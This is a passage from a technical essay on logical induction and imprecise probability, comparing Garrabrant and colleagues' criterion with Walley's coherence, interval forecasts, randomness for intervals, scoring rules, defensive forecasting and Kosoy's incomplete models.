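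Their program's prices are incoherent every day. Each day the program gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so for nearly every sentence φ, the prices of φ and "not φ" are both 0. The positive prices may also be inconsistent with one another. On day 17, for example, the reasoner might price ψ at 0.01 and "φ and ψ" at 0.12. The usual formula for conditional probability would then make φ 1,200 per cent likely given ψ, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional prices at 1.

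No computable set of single prices avoids sure loss over the completions of Peano arithmetic, so every logical inductor is open to such a loss every day. The logical induction criterion applies only to the whole series of days, so an agent whose prices for φ and "not φ" sum to 0.9 today has not yet violated it.

### Comparison with Walley's conditions

The table compares the criterion with Walley's two conditions, taking the completions of Peano arithmetic as Walley's cases.

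| | Avoiding sure loss | Coherence (Walley) | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Buying prices, which may be below selling prices | Buying prices, which may be below selling prices | One price for both buying and selling |
| Who may bet | Anyone, whatever they know | Anyone, whatever they know | Programs that write continuous strategies in polynomial time |
| Over which possibilities | All completions | All completions | The worlds still plausible on each day |
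| Over what time | One moment | One moment | An endless series of days |
| What counts as failure | A combination of bets that loses at least a fixed amount in every case | A sure loss, or a buying price that other accepted bets show to be too low | A trader whose gains have no limit while its possible losses do |
| Can a computable agent pass? | Yes, by paying nothing for unproved sentences | No | Yes |

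The two tests that a computable agent can pass conflict once it has seen a program print 1 a million times. The agent must ignore this evidence to be certain of avoiding sure loss, but a logical inductor must eventually act on evidence of this kind.

Walley's conditions would still differ from the logical induction criterion if we applied them each day to the worlds that are plausible on that day. An agent can meet these daily conditions by treating every unsettled sentence as a fair coin and conditioning on whatever the deductive process releases. However, it will price "the program prints 1 on input n" at 0.5 until the proof for that input arrives, so a trader that buys one such bet at a time and waits for the proof will gain 0.5 on each one. Coherence on every day is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a logical inductor. The criterion also tests whether the agent learns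 from its record, which no condition on a single day's prices can do.

### Guarantees only in the limit

A logical inductor can misprice sentences on any finite number of days, so every finite history of prices is the beginning of some logical inductor. Even the worst record imaginable could be continued with the prices of Garrabrant and colleagues' program. An agent that exists for only a finite time therefore cannot violate the criterion, whatever it believes. Nor can the criterion be used to judge the researchers who were confident in 2003 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. It requires only that a reasoner's price for "the exponent is 2" approach 0, because the proof that the exponent is 9/4 refutes that sentence.

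One reply is that a particular program can guarantee more than the criterion requires. In the construction, the combined trader always gains less than 1, and the other copies in it never lose more than 2 in total, so a trader in position k on the list whose losses stay below b always gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b). The trader that enforces additivity gains 0.1 on each day when the prices of φ and "not φ" sum to 0.9. It never loses anything, so b can be 1, and there must be fewer than 60 × 2^k such days after it joins on day k. This guarantee covers a finite period, but it is weak. Even if the trader were twentieth on the list, the bound would allow nearly 63 million such days.

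### The running time

The program is also far too slow to use. To find one day's prices, it may have to go through an enormous number of lists of fractions and, for each list, check every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal" and do not intend them for practical use. They compare their theory to Ray Solomonoff's account of ideal prediction from observations. No program can carry out Solomonoff's ideal, but it has inspired practical methods that combine the advice of many experts.

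I find the comparison fair as a defence of the theory, but it leaves a difficulty for anyone who wants a norm for bounded agents. The traders must run in polynomial time, while the reasoner that they cannot exploit simulates more and more of them and searches for prices by brute force. That reasoner is bounded only in the sense that it is computable. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same construction works with a weaker class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. The reasoner would then need less time but learn fewer patterns.

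No one can direct a logical inductor to work on a particular question, either. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) gives an example where this would matter. A program that can read another program's code may have to decide whether to cooperate with it before finding a proof of what the other will do. A logical inductor will have a price for "the other program cooperates", but no theorem ensures that the price is any good by the time of the decision. Savage's question about when a calculation is worth the effort also has no answer in the theory, because a logical inductor does not choose which questions to work on.

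In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objected that this leaves out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, which is what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture. He was thinking of analogies between areas of mathematics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that an efficient program can express as two matching series of sentences. If mathematicians use some procedure to guess accurately, then presumably some trader uses it too, and the reasoner's prices must become at least as accurate. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies Corfield meant would fit this form.

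### The limiting prices fail the test

If a reasoner announced the limiting prices P∞ every day from day 1, its prices would be exploitable, even though they are precisely coherent over the completions of Peano arithmetic and nobody could make a Dutch book against them. No program can do this, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices.

For each day n, Gödel's methods give a sentence φₙ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "the sentences in Dₙ refute φₙ, using only the rules for 'and', 'or' and 'not'". If the sentences in Dₙ did refute φₙ, then φₙ would be true, and Peano arithmetic could prove it by a finite calculation. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and refute φₙ, so it would be inconsistent. Assuming it is consistent, the sentences in Dₙ do not refute φₙ. So φₙ is false, and Peano arithmetic can prove that too.

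Each φₙ is therefore refutable, so its limiting price is 0, but the deductive process has not refuted it by day n. On each day n, a trader can take n bets on φₙ for free. It cannot lose money, and in some world that is still plausible on day n, φₙ is true and these bets are worth n. The trader's plausible worth therefore has no upper limit, so it exploits the prices.

This trader never collects anything, because the deductive process eventually refutes every φₙ and the bets become worthless. Its gains exist only in worlds that the process has not yet ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion is stricter in one respect than the ban on Dutch books, though they describe it as a weakening of that ban. An agent that knew every theorem would pass de Finetti's test but fail theirs, because it would know more than the deductive process had proved so far.

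We could change the definition to count a trader's gains only if they occur in every plausible world. The limiting prices would then count as unexploitable. But so would some prices that stay at 0 forever for a sentence the axioms leave open, because the trader that profits from such prices also does so only in some worlds.

The example affects computable reasoners too. A logical inductor's prices for φₙ on day n must approach 0, since the sentences are all refutable and easy to write down. But the prices cannot fall as fast as 1/n³. If they did, a trader could buy n bets on φₙ on each day n at a total cost of at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is less than 2, and would again have unlimited plausible gains. A logical inductor must therefore keep its prices slightly too high for sentences that it has good reason to think are false.

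## What changes when prices become intervals?

A logical inductor's prices for φ and "not φ" must eventually sum to 1, which looks like an argument for additive beliefs. However, the theory assumes from the start that the reasoner buys and sells at the same price. Suppose instead that on each day n it buys bets on φ at Lₙ(φ) and sells them at Uₙ(φ), which may be higher. If a trader buys a bets on φ and sells b, its trade is worth

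a[φ − Uₙ(φ)] + b[Lₙ(φ) − φ].

As before, a trader exploits the prices if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The results below about this market are derived from that definition, not taken from a published theorem.

### Gaps never help a trader

Suppose the reasoner offers every day to buy any bet at 0 and sell any bet at 1. A trader that buys a bet pays 1 for something worth at most 1, and a trader that sells one receives 0 for something worth at least 0. No trade makes a profit in any world, so no trader's worth ever rises above 0. The reasoner therefore never has to look at a proof to avoid being exploited, even by a trader with unlimited computing power.

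A reasoner can also start from a logical inductor's single prices Pₙ(φ) and put an interval around each, so that Lₙ(φ) ≤ Pₙ(φ) ≤ Uₙ(φ). No trader can exploit these intervals. If one did, a second trader could make the same trades at the single prices. For example, if the single price is 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, buying three bets costs the first trader 1.8 and the second 1.5, while selling two bets earns the first 0.8 and the second 1. The second trader would therefore be worth at least as much as the first on every day and in every world. It would have bounded losses and unbounded gains, so it would exploit the logical inductor, which is impossible.

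This argument works only if the theory allows the second trader. The first trader's strategy may refer to the endpoints of the intervals, which the second trader has to compute from the single prices. It can do this if the endpoints are continuous functions of the single prices and a trader can write those functions down in polynomial time. Adding 0.1 and capping the result at 1 is one such function. The width of the intervals may also vary by sentence and by day.

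Traders can learn from interval endpoints that jump. The daily sentence χ from earlier is "the logical inductor's price for χ today is below 0.5", and that price approaches 0.5. Suppose the reasoner buys and sells χ at exactly the logical inductor's price, but lowers its buying price for "0 = 0" to 0 when χ is true and otherwise leaves it near 1. Every interval still contains the logical inductor's price. But a trader can now buy 1 − 2L bets on χ, where L is the buying price for "0 = 0". It then buys one bet when χ is true and sells about one when χ is false, gaining about 0.5 each time. If it waits to learn whether each day's χ was true before betting again, it exploits the reasoner's prices.

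Unexploitable intervals must still satisfy some conditions. A trader could profit by buying both bets if the selling prices of φ and "not φ" kept summing to 0.9, or by selling both if the buying prices kept summing to 1.1. But the buying prices can sum to 0.2 forever. If a slow program always prints 1, the selling price for "the program prints 1 on input n" must approach 1 by day n, while the buying price can stay at 0. The interval for a single sentence need not converge either. A trader profits from swings only if it can buy at one time for less than it receives at another, so an interval can alternate forever between [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.8].

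Requiring that a reasoner not be exploitable restricts where its price intervals may lie but not how wide they may be, and it cannot settle the choice between additive and interval beliefs. A logical inductor meets this requirement, but so does a reasoner that has learned nothing and quotes a lower price of 0 and an upper price of 1 for every sentence.

### Sequences that are random for an interval

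The nearest established theory concerns infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. It began with *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (de Cooman and De Bock, 2017), and *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise* (de Cooman and De Bock, 2021) gives the fullest account. Before each outcome, a player called Forecaster announces an interval [p, q], meaning that he will buy a bet on 1 at price p and sell one at price q. A second player, Sceptic, chooses her trades, and then both learn the outcome.

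Let M(s) be Sceptic's capital after a sequence of outcomes s, and let M(s1) and M(s0) be her capital if the next outcome is 1 or 0. M is a supermartingale for the forecasts if, after every s,

max over r in [p, q] of { r M(s1) + (1 − r) M(s0) } ≤ M(s),

where [p, q] is the forecast after s. In words, no probability in the interval gives her an expected gain. For example, suppose the interval is [0.4, 0.6] and Sceptic, who has 1, buys half a bet at 0.6. She will have 1.2 if the outcome is 1 and 0.7 if it is 0. Her expected capital is 0.7 + 0.5r, which is at most 1 for every r up to 0.6.

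Sceptic starts with capital 1 and may never borrow. A sequence is computably random for the forecasts if no computable strategy makes her capital grow without limit along it. Other definitions allow Sceptic different strategies, or count a sequence as non-random only if her capital grows at a noticeable rate. In *Randomness and Imprecision*, de Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023) prove that two of the betting definitions agree with definitions based on statistical tests, under some conditions on the forecasts.

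The two arguments about interval markets have counterparts here. If Forecaster always announces [0, 1], Sceptic's capital can never increase, so every sequence is random for that forecast. Widening an interval only takes strategies away from Sceptic, so a sequence that is random for one constant interval is also random for every interval containing that one.

If a sequence is computably random for two constant intervals, it is also computably random for their overlap. De Cooman and De Bock prove this by splitting any strategy against the overlap into two, one that bets only on 1 and one that bets only on 0. The capital of the full strategy is the product of their capitals. Each of the two trades at only one end of the overlap, and that end is also an end of one of the given intervals. Because the sequence is random for that interval, the strategy's capital stays bounded, and so the product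 is bounded too.

### When the rate of ones keeps shifting

Suppose Forecaster must announce the same interval every time, but the outcomes come from two coins tossed in turn. The first lands on 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Sceptic can profit against a constant forecast of 0.5, even though about half of all outcomes are 1s, by betting on 1 when it is the first coin's turn and on 0 when it is the second's. The table shows her capital after 100 outcomes if she wins 70 of her bets and always stakes the fraction of her capital that makes it grow fastest.

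| Constant forecast | Fraction staked | Capital after 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | about 3,700 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 | about 8.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Sceptic can still beat the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, but more slowly. De Cooman and De Bock prove that the acceptable constant intervals for such a sequence are exactly those that contain both rates, so the smallest is [0.3, 0.7], with width 0.4. Their proof uses the fact that if a program selects infinitely many outcomes, choosing each before seeing it, the frequency of 1s among them must end up within any acceptable interval. Here the program selects every other outcome.

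Some sequences have no smallest acceptable interval. In another of their examples, the probability of a 1 alternates above and below 1/2 and slowly approaches it. After n outcomes, its distance from 1/2 is √(8/(n + 33)), which is 0.1 at n = 767 and 0.01 at n = 79,967. Against a constant forecast of 1/2, Sceptic can profit from these differences forever, because they shrink too slowly for her total gain to level off. Against [0.49, 0.51], she has no advantage once every later probability lies inside the interval. The acceptable intervals are those that extend past 1/2 on both sides, however slightly, so each contains a smaller acceptable one. In *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for*, Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2021) show that for many definitions of randomness, every sequence has a smallest interval for which it is random or almost random.

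These examples do not show that Forecaster needs intervals, since he could alternate between 0.7 and 0.3. The 2017 paper acknowledges this objection, and the 2021 paper answers it with a stronger theorem. For any interval I, some sequence is random for the constant forecast I but not for any computable forecasts whose greatest width is less than the width of I.

To construct such a sequence, de Cooman and De Bock list all the computable forecasting systems that are narrower than I and return to each of them infinitely often. At each return, they choose a probability inside I that lies well away from that system's forecast, which is always possible because a narrower interval cannot contain both ends of I. A sequence that is random for the chosen probabilities is also random for I, which contains them all, but Sceptic can grow rich against every narrower computable system. Sceptic cannot beat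 the chosen probabilities when they are used as single forecasts, but no program can compute them. A computable Forecaster who wants to be safe on this sequence therefore has to forecast an interval instead of a single probability.

### Does this carry over to mathematics?

The theorem has no counterpart in logical induction, although it seems to support intervals for bounded reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues' program computes unexploitable single prices for any deductive process because its opponents are weaker. Sceptic may use any computable strategy and may react abruptly to a small change in the forecast. Traders in logical induction must run in polynomial time and react continuously, so a reasoner with more computing time can simulate them all and choose its prices accordingly. A computable reasoner therefore needs intervals against opponents as powerful as itself, but not against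 these traders.

Sceptic's power also makes the theory unhelpful about the binary digits of pi. A program can compute them, so Sceptic can work out each digit before she bets on it. De Cooman and De Bock prove that a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, such as this one, is random for only one constant interval, [0, 1]. They always allow Sceptic at least the computable strategies that keep her capital positive, so their theorems don't automatically hold if she is limited to polynomial time.

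The example of the two coins carries over. Suppose that on odd days the day's sentence says a particular remote decimal digit of pi is below 7, and on even days it says a particular remote digit is below 3. If no trader can find a pattern in these digits, a logical inductor's prices approach 0.7 on odd days and 0.3 on even days. A reasoner that quoted 0.5 every day would be exploitable. A reasoner that quoted 0.29 to 0.71 would be safe, because from some day on this interval always contains the logical inductor's price. But the interval is this wide only because it leaves out the difference between odd and even days, which single prices would include.

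Other parts of the theory depend on how outcomes arrive. Sceptic learns each outcome before the next forecast, so her capital is always a definite number. But proofs may arrive late, out of order or never, so a trader's worth varies between the worlds that are still plausible. Sceptic also faces only one question at a time, with two possible answers, and the prices for 1 determine the prices for 0. The game has no separate prices for A, B and "A or B", so it cannot test whether beliefs about related sentences should be additive.

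### Paying for width

If every test of safety favours wide intervals, something else must reward narrow ones. Checking forecasts against outcomes does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. For example, a reasoner that gives each of 100 sentences an interval of 0.05 to 0.2 is calibrated if between 5 and 20 of them are true. The paper notes that a reasoner that always answers "0 to 1" is calibrated whatever happens.

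Betting can encourage a reasoner to hide what it knows. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider a bookie who expects to bet against someone who already knows the answer. When he must name a single price, his best choice is 1 if he thinks the event more likely than not and 0 if he thinks it less likely. If he may name two prices, he can quote 0 and 1 and never lose, but the gambler learns nothing about his opinion.

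Rewarding narrow intervals would settle the question in advance in favor of single prices, because they have no width and a logical inductor's single prices cannot be exploited. Requiring the width to shrink to 0 over time would also make prices additive in the limit. The selling prices of φ and "not φ" cannot stay below 1 in total, and their buying prices cannot stay above 1 in total, so both sums must approach 1 as the gap between buying and selling prices disappears.

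A fairer reward would give a reasoner its best expected result when it reports the interval it holds. The Brier score does this for single probabilities. Its penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. A forecaster with a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.3 if it reports 1. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that the honest report is always the unique best one in expectation.

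In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) announced that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper, and the full paper appeared in 2012. Their theorem concerns continuous scores, and the Brier score shows the difficulty. Suppose that we keep it for single forecasts, and that a report of "0.6 to 0.8" has a penalty of 0.09 if the sentence is true. A report of 0.7 has the same penalty in that case, and a penalty of 0.49 if the sentence is false. There are three possibilities for the interval's penalty if the sentence is false:

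- If it is below 0.49, a forecaster with a probability of exactly 0.7 does better by reporting the interval.
- If it is above 0.49, a report of 0.7 is never worse than the interval and sometimes better.
- If it is exactly 0.49, the score treats the two reports alike.

Changing the penalty from 0.09 doesn't help, because for any penalty, some single forecast does at least as well as the interval in one case and can be compared with it in the other.

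In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that two of the philosopher Jim Joyce's views are incompatible. He holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that sets of probabilities should represent beliefs.

### Replies to the impossibility theorem

One reply brings in the person who will use the forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that we can evaluate an interval forecast only relative to data and a decision problem. They assume a cautious user who prepares for the worst probability in the set. Their score is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report is never worse than another, but a dishonest one can do equally well. They also find that good scores and good calibration do not always go together for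 interval forecasts, as they do for single-probability forecasts.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, first show how little a score can do without such a user. Suppose reporting honestly must have at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster has no opinion, that set includes certainty that the sentence is true and certainty that it is false, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report whether the sentence is true or false. But a forecaster with the interval 0.6 to 0.8 must expect to score at least as well by reporting that interval as by reporting "0 to 1". Both requirements can be met only if the two reports get the same score whether the sentence is true or false, so the score cannot reward the narrower interval.

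Singh and colleagues' solution is for the user to average the two ends of the reported interval using a randomly drawn weight. The user acts on the resulting probability and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. The forecaster knows how the weight will be drawn but not its value. If the user always took the midpoint, "0.6 to 0.8" and 0.7 would earn the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that with random weights, the honest interval is the unique best report.

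Suppose the payment is a Brier penalty and all weights are equally likely. A forecaster with the interval 0.6 to 0.8 expects an extra penalty of about 0.003 if it reports 0.7 instead, and about 0.093 if it reports 0 to 1. These figures assume that it evaluates each draw by applying the drawn weight to its own interval. If it treats the draw as a random event unconnected with whether the sentence is true, it does better by reporting 0.7. The average penalty for reporting 0.6 to 0.8 is then about 0.093 if the sentence is true and 0.493 if it is false, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for reporting 0.7. The method therefore rewards honest intervals only if the forecaster uses the user's weights to resolve its own indecision.

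According to Singh and colleagues, Konek accepts that intervals cannot be scored exactly as single probabilities are, and regards this as part of what imprecision is. His scores depend on a parameter that sets how much weight to give the best and worst expected results, so choosing between reports with them also requires something beyond the interval itself.

Schervish and colleagues use an ordinary strictly proper score for single forecasts, rather than scoring intervals, and ask which forecasts the agent would be willing to submit. If the agent accepts every forecast that is best under at least one probability in its set, and no others, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set, so an observer who learns all of them learns the set. But if the agent chooses the forecast with the best worst-case expected score, it submits only one number. With the Brier score, this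 is the number in its interval closest to 0.5, so an agent with the interval 0.6 to 0.8 reports 0.6, and an agent with no opinion reports 0.5.

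## Can single probabilities learn laws that settle only part of the truth?

Scoring rules handle interval forecasts badly, but intervals may still have a place in what a forecaster learns, even if it announces only single probabilities. Take a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it:

00 11 11 00 11 00 00 11 …

Suppose each even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while somebody may choose the odd-numbered bits by any method. This law settles only half of the sequence, so no single probability distribution expresses it, but the set of all distributions under which the even bits repeat does. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls a convex set of this kind an incomplete model. Across the set, the probability that the next odd bit is 1 ranges from 0 to 1, but once that bit has appeared, every distribution assigns probability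 1 to the following even bit matching it.

Laws that settle only part of the truth are common. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the example of a program that learns to label images of handwritten characters. A fairly simple rule may connect each image with its label, although no simple rule generates the images.

### How a Bayesian can miss half a law

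A Bayesian forecaster usually divides its belief among complete hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every bit. Suppose it starts with equal belief in two of them:

- Repeat: the odd bits are fair coin tosses, and each even bit repeats the one before.
- Zeros: every odd bit is 0, and the even bits are fair coin tosses.

Suppose that the actual sequence is all 0s. Both hypotheses give each pair 00 a probability of 1/2, so they are equally probable again after every pair. Halfway through a pair, the forecaster has just seen a 0 that Zeros predicted with certainty and Repeat with probability 1/2. It now gives Zeros probability 2/3 and Repeat 1/3, so it expects the bit to repeat with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This probability is the same in every pair, although the law of repetition always holds, because Zeros predicts the odd bits better than Repeat does, which offsets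 its worse predictions of the even bits.

A third hypothesis, that every bit is 0, would solve the problem here. In general, though, the odd bits may follow no pattern that the forecaster has a hypothesis for.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, with more weight for shorter programs. But Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, and the predictor's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. The predictor gives each finite string x a value M(x), and some programs print x and then stop printing. M(x) is therefore greater than M(x0) + M(x1), and the difference is the probability it gives to the sequence ending after x. If the predictor rescales its probabilities for 0 and 1 so that they sum to 1, its forecasts converge to the truth on every bit that a computable rule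 settles.

These two results are weaker evidence against non-additive beliefs than they seem. If we read M's values as buying prices, the price of the wrong bit approaches 0, but the price of the right one keeps falling short of 1. Making the prices additive removes the shortfall. However, the shortfall comes from an odd belief that the data are about to stop, not from caution about the next bit. It may also depend on technical details, since Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think that only some of the standard versions of M fail this way.

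### Forecasting by balancing the bets

Another way to learn partial laws is to let each law bet against the forecaster. The method goes back to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*. In their game, Forecaster names a single price, but only after Sceptic has announced a continuous function S(p), the number of bets on 1 that she will buy at each price p. When the bit y appears, she gains

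S(p)(y − p).

If S(p) is 0 at some price, Forecaster names that price. Otherwise, S is either positive everywhere, and he names 1, or negative everywhere, and he names 0. Sceptic's capital therefore never grows, whatever the bits turn out to be. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) attributes the essential idea to Levin. Logical inductors also set their prices by finding a point where the opponent cannot gain.

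*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes instead of foreseeing anything. Its simplest forecaster only has to keep its average forecast close to the average outcome. It repeats the last bit it saw, and after T bits the two averages differ by at most 1/T. The forecaster passes this test without any information about the next bit, so the quality of a defensive forecaster's predictions depends on which bets it defends against.

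Partial laws can supply better bets. Suppose that one law puts the chance of a 1 at 0.7 or more every time, and another puts it at 0.4 or less. Each law has a gambler with a capital of 1, who trades whenever the price breaks the law. The number of bets is the gambler's capital multiplied by the distance between the price and the nearest price the law allows. If the high-chance gambler has capital a and the low-chance gambler has b, then for prices between 0.4 and 0.7,

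S(p) = a(0.7 − p) − b(p − 0.4).

This is 0 at p = (0.7a + 0.4b)/(a + b), so the first price is 0.55. The high-chance gambler buys 0.15 of a bet at this price and, if the bit is 1, gains 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.0675 from the low-chance gambler. The next price is then about 0.56.

In effect, the two gamblers trade only with each other, so their combined capital is always 2. If the chance of a 1 is at least 0.7 every time, the high-chance gambler's capital would grow without limit unless the price approached 0.7. That capital can't exceed 2, so the price approaches 0.7 with probability 1, and Forecaster learns the true law using a single price each time.

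### Kosoy's theorem

Kosoy proves a much more general result. For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster with additive probabilities that learns every true model on the list. A model is true if it contains the distribution that generates the observations. Several models may be true at once, and the forecasts converge to all of them with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution from within a model on the list and bases the choice on the forecasts.

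After each observation, this forecaster announces a probability distribution over the entire future. To compare the forecast with a model, we condition every distribution in the model on the observations so far and measure the distance from the forecast to the nearest one. Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which defines the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the expectations they give to any gamble whose size and steepness add up to at most 1. A gamble's steepness is the most that its payoff can change between two futures, relative to how far apart they are.

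For the repeated bits, two futures are 1 apart if they differ in the next bit, 1/2 apart if they first differ one bit later, then 1/4, and so on. After each observation, this distance has to be measured from the new next bit. If it were always measured from the start of the sequence, any two futures with the same long past would count as almost identical, and every forecaster would converge trivially.

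The theorem guarantees that, for any fixed k, the forecast probability that the bits will match k pairs from now approaches 1. Because distant bits count for little, it does not guarantee the same for the claim that all future pairs will match.

The proof gives each model a series of gamblers, one for each margin of error. If the forecast lies outside a model by more than the margin, then by the Hahn–Banach separation theorem there is a gamble worth more under every distribution in the model than under the forecast. Suppose the forecast treats the next odd bit and the even bit after it as independent fair coins. A bet that pays 1 if they match then costs 0.5, but it is worth 1 under every distribution that satisfies the law of repetition. The model's lower prevision for the bet, in Walley's terms, is higher than the forecaster's price, so anyone who believes the model should buy it.

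Separation works only for convex sets. If a model allowed the chance of a 1 to be only 0.2 or 0.8, no bet on the next bit could expose a forecast of 0.5, because any bet at that forecast's odds that gains on average at 0.8 loses on average at 0.2. Such bets therefore cannot push a forecaster out of the gap between 0.2 and 0.8.

Each gambler bets only when its expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of what it risks, and waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled. If the model is true, then with probability 1 the gambler's losses stay bounded, and its gains stay bounded only if its bets have a finite total size. Kosoy combines the gamblers with budgets and weights, as in logical induction, and uses a fixed-point theorem to find forecasts against which none of them can make unlimited gains. The bets of every gambler for a true model must therefore shrink toward zero, which happens only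 if the forecasts approach the model.

The theorem matters for agents that are part of the world they predict. As Kosoy points out, a forecaster always needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers, so it cannot have a complete hypothesis about a world more complex than itself. It may still have an incomplete hypothesis that is true. An agent can therefore use imprecise hypotheses while holding precise beliefs.

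### A predictor that can consult itself

Kosoy builds a special forecaster for each list of models and does not say how fast it learns. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives a rate for a single universal predictor, but for a narrower class of models.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether another program, given a certain history, outputs 1 with probability above p. Always giving definite answers would sometimes lead to a contradiction, because a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, so this program can consistently output 1 half the time. If a program might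 never halt, the oracle also divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so every hypothesis is additive.

Kusum considers a predictor, ξ, that does almost as well as any hypothesis that such programs can express. If K is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis ν, then for every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) ν(x).

Programs with the oracle can also compute ξ's own forecasts, so a hypothesis can refer to them. This isn't true of Solomonoff's predictor, because a program can approach its forecasts only in the limit.

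Given an incomplete model, Kusum constructs a comparison hypothesis that follows the model on the bits it settles and copies ξ on the rest. If the model restricts the chance of a 1 to an interval, the comparison hypothesis uses the value in the interval closest to ξ's forecast. This solves the difficulty in the Repeat and Zeros example. The comparison hypothesis does exactly as well as ξ on the odd bits, so its performance there doesn't offset its success on the even bits.

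The log-loss of a forecast is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. ξ's total log-loss can exceed that of the comparison hypothesis by at most

(K + C) ln 2,

where K is now the number of bits needed to describe the model and C is a constant. Suppose K + C is 100, so the limit is about 69.3. On the repeated bits, the comparison hypothesis has no log-loss, while ξ loses ln 2 whenever it gives the right bit a probability of 1/2. It can therefore give a repeated bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and 0.9 or less at most 657 times, however long the sequence is.

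For models with intervals, Kusum proves that the expected sum of squared distances between the forecasts and the intervals is at most half this limit. With the same 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside their interval is at most about 3,466. The interval may change with the history, but a program must be able to compute its endpoints. A similar bound holds for events that depend on the next m bits.

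Solomonoff's rescaled predictor also learns the repeated bits, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it can learn them so slowly that its errors on them have an infinite sum, even though the errors shrink toward zero. They compare this to a person who is nearly sure every evening that the sun will rise the next day, but who also expects that it will fail to rise on some day. The sum can be infinite only on sequences that no program can generate.

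| Forecaster | Probability of the repeated bit | Total error on repeated bits |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's, not rescaled | Need not approach 1 | Can be infinite |
| Solomonoff's, rescaled | Approaches 1 | Can be infinite |
| Kusum's ξ | Approaches 1 | At most (K + C) ln 2 |

### Do these results apply to mathematics?

Kosoy and Kusum's results concern sequences of observations. Like the game with interval forecasts, they assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but a proof might not arrive that soon.

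Limited computation is a more serious obstacle. A short program generates the digits of pi, so Solomonoff's predictor and ξ both have a complete hypothesis for them and quickly become almost certain of every digit. These predictors need incomplete models only for data that no program can generate, whereas a bounded agent would need them for data that a program generates too slowly. Kosoy leaves computational complexity aside, and no ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle. Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain much better bounds for classification rules that run within a time limit, but that limit doesn't apply to the predictor.

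Logical inductors can learn some partial laws about sentences. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that φₙ and ψₙ are equivalent for each n, but the proof is found only long after day n and nobody can tell which pairs are true. A trader can wait until the price of φₙ is at least 0.1 below the price of ψₙ, buy φₙ, sell ψₙ and hold both bets until the proof appears. It then gains at least 0.1 whether the two sentences are true or false, and it can repeat the trade. The prices in each pair must therefore converge, even though the law does not settle whether either sentence is true. This argument follows from the definition of exploitation and uses a single price for each sentence.

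### Which numbers are filler?

Partial knowledge therefore does not force an agent to have non-additive beliefs. But an additive forecaster has to give a probability for every bit, including bits that no law settles, and its forecasts do not show which probabilities are based on something it has learned. The table shows three forecasters that all give the next bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1. Each can buy a bet on 1 for 0.45.

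| What the forecaster has learned about the chance of a 1 | Forecast | Expected gain from buying at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| It is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | −0.45 to 0.55 |

A law can also bound a forecast on only one side. In the two-gambler example, the price approaches 0.7 even if the true chance of a 1 is 0.9, because once the price reaches 0.7, no gambler bets that it is too low. The law rules out prices below 0.7 but gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9.

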